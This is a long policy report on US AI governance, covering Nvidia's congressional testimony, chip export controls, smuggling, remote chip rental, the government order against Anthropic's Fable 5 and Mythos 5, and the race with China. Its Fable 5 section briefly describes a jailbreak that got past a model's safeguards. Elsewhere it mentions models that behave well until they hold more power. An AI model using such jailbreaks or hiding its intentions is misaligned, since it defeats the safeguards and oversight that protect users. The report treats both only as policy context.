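A closed session also leaves more time for detailed questions, and separate interviews make it harder for witnesses to match their stories. Leaders of two House committees questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, compared with three or four hours in the Senate. They questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day and said that his answers contradicted Huang's, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

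However, more time in private does not always produce a clearer answer. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had acknowledged on 1 December that some American AI chips had reached China, but had not specifically said that they were Nvidia's. Huang said publicly two days later that they were. Until the House releases the transcripts, the public also depends on members' accounts, which can be confused. WKYU reported that Huang himself told the House members that Alice Huang had asked him for a job, while KIOS reported that Teter told them the next day and that Meeks complained that Huang had not mentioned it.

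Congress divides AI oversight among many committees. Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs deal with export controls, the intelligence committees see classified evidence, and other committees question AI developers. A committee studying smuggled chips may therefore learn little about stolen model weights, even though the same foreign company could use both. Lawmakers have discussed creating a new Senate committee to bring AI regulation together but have not agreed to do so.

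The majority party usually decides who receives a subpoena. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Warren will become chair of the Banking Committee. Meeks plans more public hearings, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Scott does not expect the handover to prevent subpoenas to Nvidia's directors. Trump wants Congress to end the investigation if it finds nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’*.

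Delay may be the hardest problem to solve. Closed sessions can protect secrets, but they don't make witnesses testify sooner. Nearly six months passed between the June hearing that Huang declined to attend and his public testimony in December, longer than the best open-weight models' recent four-month lag. Senators also asked about a customer that Nvidia had dropped almost 18 months earlier.

### Proposals before the next Congress

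According to WPXI, the leading AI safety proposals for the next Congress would set federal safety standards, require continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, make developers report incidents and impose transparency rules on high-risk models. Some lawmakers also want developers to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. There is no consensus yet on which of these proposals should become law.

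Evaluations, incident reports and kill switches would have uneven effects on actors abroad. An evaluation before release could reveal that a model is good at hacking while there is still time to warn hospitals and power companies. Incident reports could alert foreign governments to a breach. But a developer's kill switch would not stop copies that other people have stolen or downloaded.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. If enforced, the ban would stop the leading American laboratories from building it. Anyone who steals or distills American models would also have less advanced ones to copy. However, the ban would not by itself prevent developers elsewhere from building superintelligence.

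Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override state laws. A single national standard would be simpler for companies, but a weak one could remove duties that states already impose. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. But supporters of regulation are more hopeful than they were a year ago. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing limits.

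Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats could look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March. According to WPXI, the framework asked Congress to protect children, contain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A law limited to those aims might pass more easily, but it would do little about stolen model weights, smuggled chips or terrorists using downloaded models.

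## Can export controls keep chips and models from rivals?

Export controls have made advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to get, but several still train models only months behind the frontier. An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign people or places. This kind of rule suits chips fairly well, because they are physical objects that few companies can make, but it suits models badly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two of its models, and the company complied by switching them off for everyone.

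### Why governments control chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train leading models. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes of the H200. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these three companies can influence most of the world's supply. The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made chips on the grounds that their makers use American technology.

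Training a leading model takes many chips at once. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports an estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3 needed thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two to three months. That many chips fill a data centre and use megawatts of power, and investigators can question the sellers, shippers and landlords involved. Copying a model's weights involves far fewer people whom investigators could question.

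### From a ban to licensed sales

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. It limited chips' performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for China with slower connections. A year later BIS dropped the limit on connections and added one on performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS wanted to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones. The new rules also covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

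In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to the fast memory that AI chips depend on. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024), the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. A month later the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025), but the Trump administration never enforced it.

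President Trump tightened the chip controls, then loosened them. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia warns Chinese clients of limited H20 chip supply* (2025) reports that Nvidia could sell China its H20, a weaker chip, until April 2025. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set for these sales in January 2026. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through.

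David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, hoped that selling China an older chip would take customers away from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Within days, he said that Beijing had worked out the plan and was rejecting the chips (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*).

He was largely right. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not explain why.

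### The rules in force now

A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The table lists its main provisions alongside the earlier rules on sales to China. The summary of the new provisions draws on Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

| What | Where or for whom | Rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
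| Blackwell and Rubin chips, Nvidia's best | China | No sales |
| H200 and similar chips | Approved Chinese buyers | Licence, case by case |
| Advanced AI chips | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and the seller reports each month |
| Advanced AI chips | United Arab Emirates | Licence, except for dealings between preapproved organisations |
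| Advanced AI chips in any foreign data centre | Large-scale remote use by companies based in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other countries | Licence; existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
| Weights of closed models | Anywhere | No standing control |

As the last row shows, the November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The government can still act against a particular model, as it did in June, but no general rule now requires a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad.

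### Smuggling

Smugglers usually buy chips openly in a country where the sale is legal and then move them. A trading company or data-centre operator orders servers for a plausible purpose and resells them to another company, and someone later ships them to China under false paperwork. Chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators in December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. During that time a seller can't easily tell a delayed installation from a theft.

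American prosecutors have brought several large chip-smuggling cases. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men with diverting servers to China. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and that the men set out dummy machines for inspectors to find.

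The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Huang was asked about, has moved more slowly. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents months into the case, which then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List. A source told WKYU that the Justice Department does not view Nvidia as a target of its smuggling investigations.

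Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used press reports and market evidence to estimate that they moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times used contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China in three months of 2025. At $70,000 a chip, roughly what Blackwell chips cost in one Malaysian data centre, that would be about 14,000 chips. The true number is probably higher, because the newspaper counted only sales it could document. The think tank's estimate can include undocumented sales, but it relies much more on assumptions.

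### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. In October 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of such chips. One installation in Malaysia reportedly has 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

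The new rule requires a licence when a data centre gives companies from the listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two linked buildings. If a data centre's operator won't say who its customers are, the exporter has to resolve that doubt before shipping.

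The limit is low enough to obstruct the training of large models. Suppose a developer needs 4,000 Blackwells for ten weeks to train a model, and each Blackwell does the work of two H100s. With 750 H100s, the training would take about two years. A developer could rent 700 chips in each of several unlinked data centres, but training works best when the chips can exchange data quickly. It could still use the scattered chips to answer customers' requests.

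The rule may not survive a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to tell cloud companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS had also asked Congress for a new law on such rentals, the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed. It now claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited them. If a court disagrees, data centres that rented out computing power in this way before November will have broken no rule, and the new limit may need an act of Congress.

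Renting may have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did. The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre sales by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year. At $70,000 a chip, that is roughly 630,000 to 890,000 chips, several times the middle estimate for smuggling in 2024. Some of those chips would have served customers with no link to China, and Nvidia says it has enough other buyers to avoid any loss.

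### Stockpiles and Chinese chips

A company that expects a ban can buy early. The October 2023 rules took effect a month after BIS announced them, which gave buyers time to place extra orders. BIS seems to have learned from this, because the November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication and exempted only shipments already on their way. Stockpiled chips work for years, but they fall behind as Nvidia releases better ones.

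In the longer term, China could get around the controls by making its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's Ascend 910C as still behind Nvidia's chips but increasingly usable for training and running models. In December 2025, Beijing was considering as much as $70 billion in support for its chip industry. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines, which only a few countries produce, are meant to limit how quickly China can turn that money into chips.

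### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a small research group, published evidence that several Chinese developers have used chips they cannot legally import. Its paper, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, examines the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Six models released since April 2026 match Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies match Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200.

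The method relies on the random numbers that a developer fills a model with before training adjusts them. The numbers come from a formula, so the same starting value always gives the same sequence. The software divides the work of generating them among the chip's processing units, and this division leaves a pattern in the numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips have 132 such units and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Enough of the original numbers survive training for the researchers to test which arrangement reproduces them. They tried the method on 24 models whose developers had named the chips they used, and it was right every time.

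However, the pattern shows only which chips produced the starting numbers. A developer could in principle have done the rest of the training on other chips, though it would have little reason to. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the researchers cannot tell where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules. A Blackwell rented in Malaysia leaves the same pattern as one smuggled into Shenzhen. The researchers estimate that some of the training clusters had about 3,000 to 4,000 chips and cost $200 million to $300 million, but say they are not confident in these numbers.

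If the numbers are roughly right, even a small amount of smuggling provides enough chips to train a leading model. The lowest estimate for 2024, 10,000 chips, would cover at least one such training run. To prevent that, the United States would have to block nearly every smuggling route. Much looser enforcement can still limit a rival's total computing power, which determines how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers or soldiers can use the finished model.

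### Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can say by how much. The best evidence is that these companies rent chips in Malaysia and buy from smugglers, which they would not need to do if they could get enough good chips at home. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that when BIS restricted rentals, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of an American policy, although complaining about it might help to get it changed.

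The four-month lag of the best open-weight models doesn't show that the controls have failed, because the lag might have been shorter without them. Distillation, which needs fewer chips than training from scratch, may also have hidden part of the controls' effect.

Critics say the controls have made China a stronger competitor by creating a protected market for Huawei. Nvidia claimed in December 2025 that three years of "overbroad" controls had helped America's foreign competitors. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument because the controls reduce its sales, but Huawei has improved since 2022 and Chinese buyers have had more reason to use its chips. But Beijing kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington approved their sale. This suggests that Beijing wants independence from American chips whether or not the United States sells them, so lifting the controls would not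 necessarily have kept Huawei small.

The chip shortage gives Chinese engineers a reason to use less compute, but much of the efficiency gain that some people credit to it would have come anyway. The compute needed for a given level of performance was already halving about every eight months in the decade before the controls. When Chinese developers publish their methods, American companies can use them too, and they have more chips to run them on.

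The February deadline for existing data centres may be a better test. If the controls matter and the new rule holds, Chinese developers should release fewer large models in late 2027 or fall further behind. If neither happens, they either found other chips or depended less on rented ones than it seemed.

### Why a small group hardly notices

Chip controls do little to stop terrorists or criminals from running a model that already exists. The November rule sets its limit at about 750 H100s, but a compressed copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2 fits on a server with eight. Smaller models run on a gaming computer. The rule applies to companies based in the listed countries, so it does not cover an extortion gang that rents one server in Europe under a false name.

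Lowering the limit to eight chips would not solve this. Universities, hospitals and start-ups often rent servers of that size, so a cloud company would have to pick out one hostile customer among them. Attackers who use stolen access keys or break into other people's cloud accounts never appear as customers.

Chip controls can still affect small groups indirectly. Most of these groups depend on models that larger companies publish, and many of the best open-weight models come from China. If the controls delay those models by six months, everyone who relies on them gets them six months later, including hospitals and other defenders.

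### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has tried once to control access to a particular model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available only to selected customers. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

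The order rested on export control law, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so the order could apply in Anthropic's own offices. Answering a question through a hosted model is less clearly an export, since the weights stay with the company. Anthropic could perhaps have objected on the basis of BIS's old advice to cloud companies, but it obeyed, and the order ended before anyone settled the point.

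Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the danger, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It says the jailbreak was little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor, already known flaws without a jailbreak. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that researchers, reportedly at Amazon, found the jailbreak. It also cites an unconfirmed claim from anonymous sources that officials feared a China-linked group might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos.

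The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not separate its users by nationality in real time, as eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reports. An online service may know a customer's payment card and internet address, but neither shows citizenship. Many people also use a model through other companies' software. If an American firm's sales program sent a Canadian employee's request to Fable, Anthropic would see only the firm's account.

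Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses, so the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical evidence. Dean Ball, a former White House official, warned that customers should expect to prove their citizenship, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer defended the order, saying that some things matter more than revenue.

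Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government, which had blacklisted it as a supplier after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. There is no public proof that the dispute influenced the order. But because the reasons were secret and the evidence was verbal, outsiders can't easily rule that out, which is a practical argument for the kind of process Anthropic wanted.

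The Commerce Department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted cyber-defence partners, then withdrew the whole order on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that a licence was "no longer required". The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and help write standards for future models. Fable returned on 1 July, with reduced limits on use for the first week.

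These 18 days show that a government can shut down a hosted model worldwide within hours, which it could never do with open weights. They also show that nationality is a poor way to decide who may use a hosted model. A passport check would have excluded Anthropic's foreign engineers and hospitals in allied countries, while a Chinese spy with a stolen American account might have passed. Anthropic would have caught more of the people the order was meant to stop by checking customers' identities more thoroughly and monitoring what they did, as it already does to catch distillers.

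An order like this also can't reach foreign open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced about two months later.

### The bills before Congress

Congress is close to passing three bills that would tighten the chip controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the bill before the final vote.

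The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would make the ban permanent. The bill would also give Congress more oversight of chip exports and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The White House added provisions on the use of chips in foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), although Trump had not endorsed the bills by then. If passed, those provisions could give the November rule the legal basis it may lack.

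The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls directly on those countries' companies. An earlier draft banned the companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current draft allows servicing with American permission, a significant concession because the machines need regular maintenance.

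The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported chips, or at least to keep an inventory of them. An industry group that includes Nvidia used to argue that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. Three days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require its smaller cloud customers outside the United States to install software that can report the chips' location.

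### How a chip could prove where it is

The most promising kind of location check measures how long a chip takes to respond. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signed response returns to a computer in Singapore within five milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up, and so can't easily pass off a chip in China as one in Singapore.

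The check fails if someone extracts the key, because another machine in Singapore could then respond in place of the missing chip. Software that only reports a location is easier to fool, since the owner controls the computer it runs on. A chip with no internet connection can't respond. Some honest customers disconnect their machines for security, and new chips may sit in boxes for months, so investigators would have to decide when a missing response is suspicious enough to justify a visit.

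Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. A Blackwell chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were using it over the internet. Regulators would still need the data centre's customer records, and staff to check them. Chips smuggled before the checks began would also go undetected unless their owners installed the new software.

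## Does competition with rivals justify looser rules at home?

Competition with China is a good argument against a long American pause that China does not join. It is a much weaker argument against rules on security, testing and incident reporting, which take developers little time and can help protect their lead. Politicians often cite this competition to oppose regulation in general, without saying which rules they mean.

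### The argument and who makes it

The full argument for looser rules needs five premises:

1. Losing the lead in AI to China would do the United States great harm.
2. Strict domestic rules would use up much of the lead.
3. China would not hold back its own developers to match.
4. The United States would use its lead well.
5. Looser rules would not themselves speed the spread of dangerous capabilities.

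American officials talk most about the harm of losing the AI race. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China getting ahead was the "biggest risk" of AI (Quaggin, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, 2026). That month, Republican Senator Jim Banks told a Senate hearing that the leading nation would "command the high ground in military power" (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). President Trump said in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*).

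Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argues that regulation would threaten the US lead in AI. He warned that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate, according to Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Two days later, he said "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" and that companies "can self-regulate", Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports. But in March he had asked Congress for a national framework with safeguards, while urging it to resist "the siren song of control", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*.

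Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the usual reason for expecting no restraint from China when he said in January that companies could not slow down because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expects the United States to use its lead well and calls it "the superhero" of the contest. Officials seldom defend the premise that looser rules won't spread dangerous capabilities, but the argument fails without it, because spreading them would help the rivals the United States wants to beat.

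Technology companies have argued for years that competition with rivals justifies looser rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Mark Zuckerberg telling the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. A company that gains from this argument may still be right about China, but its interest is a good reason to ask for evidence of how far a rule would set America back.

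### How harmful would losing the lead be?

Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He argues that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run risks that American companies prevent. Even if those projects avoided a disaster, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it.

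One problem is that countries can lead in different things. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has more robots in its factories. To build and use drones, an army needs minerals, factories and trained units as well as a good model. A Chinese lead of a few weeks on general benchmarks would probably change little, but a model that found flaws in American weapons systems faster than American engineers could fix them would be a serious threat, even if it did worse on those benchmarks.

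Falling behind is more dangerous if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader could use its better AI to build its next model and widen a small lead. But faster progress would also leave people less time to check what the models do. Bauschard points out that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control, yet assumes that Chinese AI would remain under the Chinese state's control. If nobody can control the most advanced systems, it matters less which country built them.

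A very large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it succeeded.

### What different rules would cost

Pausing training uses up far more of a lead than testing a model before release. The table is based on the assumptions that American developers are four months ahead, which is about how far the best open-weight models have lagged recently, and that their Chinese rivals keep their present pace.

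| Rule on American developers | Position after one year |
|---|---|
| Two weeks of tests before each release, while other training continues | 3.5 months ahead |
| Progress 10 percent slower | 2.8 months ahead |
| Progress 50 percent slower | 2 months behind |
| Complete pause | 8 months behind |

Testing delays don't accumulate from one model to the next, because the developer can train the next model during the tests, but a slower pace of development shrinks the lead further every month. These figures overstate the loss if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, since slower American progress would give them less to copy.

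Security rules can even lengthen a country's lead over its rivals. Requiring a laboratory to protect its weights and training methods better makes them harder for a rival to steal, though it slows research somewhat. Incident reporting takes staff time but hardly affects training, and it can help other companies avoid the same accident.

Compliance also costs money. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb this cost more easily than new competitors. It gives no figures, but the concern is reasonable. A $5 million audit would add half a percent to a $1 billion training budget and double a $5 million one. A legislature can avoid most of this problem by limiting the rules to the largest developers, as California has done.

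### Does China regulate AI, and would it slow down?

China already regulates AI, mostly to control what services tell the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output within political limits, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules don't limit how fast a laboratory may improve its models, but China's experience shows that developers can stay within a few months of the frontier while complying with a good deal of regulation.

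In September 2026 China released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Thorbecke reports that it describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control. China also published it in English, which suggests to her that the government wanted Western readers. In June, President Xi Jinping had warned of a "loss of control". So Chinese leaders openly acknowledge some of the risks that worry American researchers.

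Chinese officials still reject calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that China's government sees the idea as an American effort to preserve technological dominance. When Amodei called in September for democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" disrupt global AI governance. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's development. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach a level where they could feel the risks themselves.

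The evidence therefore supports the premise that China would not match an American slowdown, at least one that Americans present as a way to stay ahead, but not the broader claim that China would take no precautions. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does. For example, China has its own reasons to stop AI agents from breaking into Chinese hospitals.

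American policy may also affect what China does. Advocates of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would prefer mutual restraint but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's interest, because it increases the risk of catastrophe and makes the other side more likely to race.

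### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show mathematically how competition can make developers less careful. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ (mu). It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is:

c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and as good as its own success when e is 0.

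Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 for the leader and 0.5 for the rival. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The rival would then choose a level below 0.2 and win, because it gains nothing from the leader's success. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where the rival could win only by making a disaster certain. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent.

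The next table averages over all possible capabilities when µ is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams makes a disaster less likely in every case, but knowledge of teams' capabilities makes one more likely, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks and a leader that sees a close rival takes fewer precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, though, knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, because the leader can see when it is far enough ahead to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

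The same model can show what happens if a law sets the leader's level of safety. This table again uses the teams with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1.

| Law | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Leader must reach 0.4 | Rival | Just under 0.1 | Just over 90% |
| Leader must reach 0.9 | Rival | Just under 0.6 | Just over 40% |
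| Both must reach 0.9 | Leader | 0.9 | 10% |

A slightly stricter law for the leader alone gives the worst result, because the rival can win only by taking almost no precautions. A much stricter law reduces the chance of disaster even though the leader loses, because the rival can win without such large risks. A leader that considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster would still oppose the much stricter law. A law that binds both is safest and lets the leader win.

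### Which assumptions drive the result

In the model, every increase in safety slows a team down by the same amount. If some precautions don't slow the leader down, it can adopt them without losing. A commenter on the LessWrong page *ai arms race* argues that developers need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. An agent that attacks its user's business partners, for instance, would be hard to sell. The argument seems to hold for many everyday faults, but less so for a model that behaves well until it has more power.

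*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster harms all teams equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, the risk falls on the developer that ignores safety, so it has more reason to be careful. A company that fails a security audit might lose its own customers, but a loss of control over powerful AI could harm everyone.

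Real competition hasn't had just one winner either. A developer that loses the lead can regain it with its next release, so it has less reason to take risks. If AI that improves itself makes one developer's lead permanent, real competition will be closer to what the model assumes.

Armstrong and colleagues also leave out copying. If the rival raised its capability from 0.5 to 0.7 by stealing the leader's methods, the leader would cut its own safety from 0.3 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise from 70 to 90 percent. Better security would therefore make the leader safer as well as protect its lead.

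Researchers disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a country that is behind stops racing once it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, while cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If the model is right, sharing evidence of danger with China could slow the race more than another restriction on Nvidia would.

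### Would the United States use its lead well?

An American lead in AI might be better than a Chinese one and still be open to abuse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei opposes any government, even a democracy, using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against its own people. He also worries that a few people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. A law could limit these uses without slowing AI development, so the race with China is no reason to leave them unregulated.

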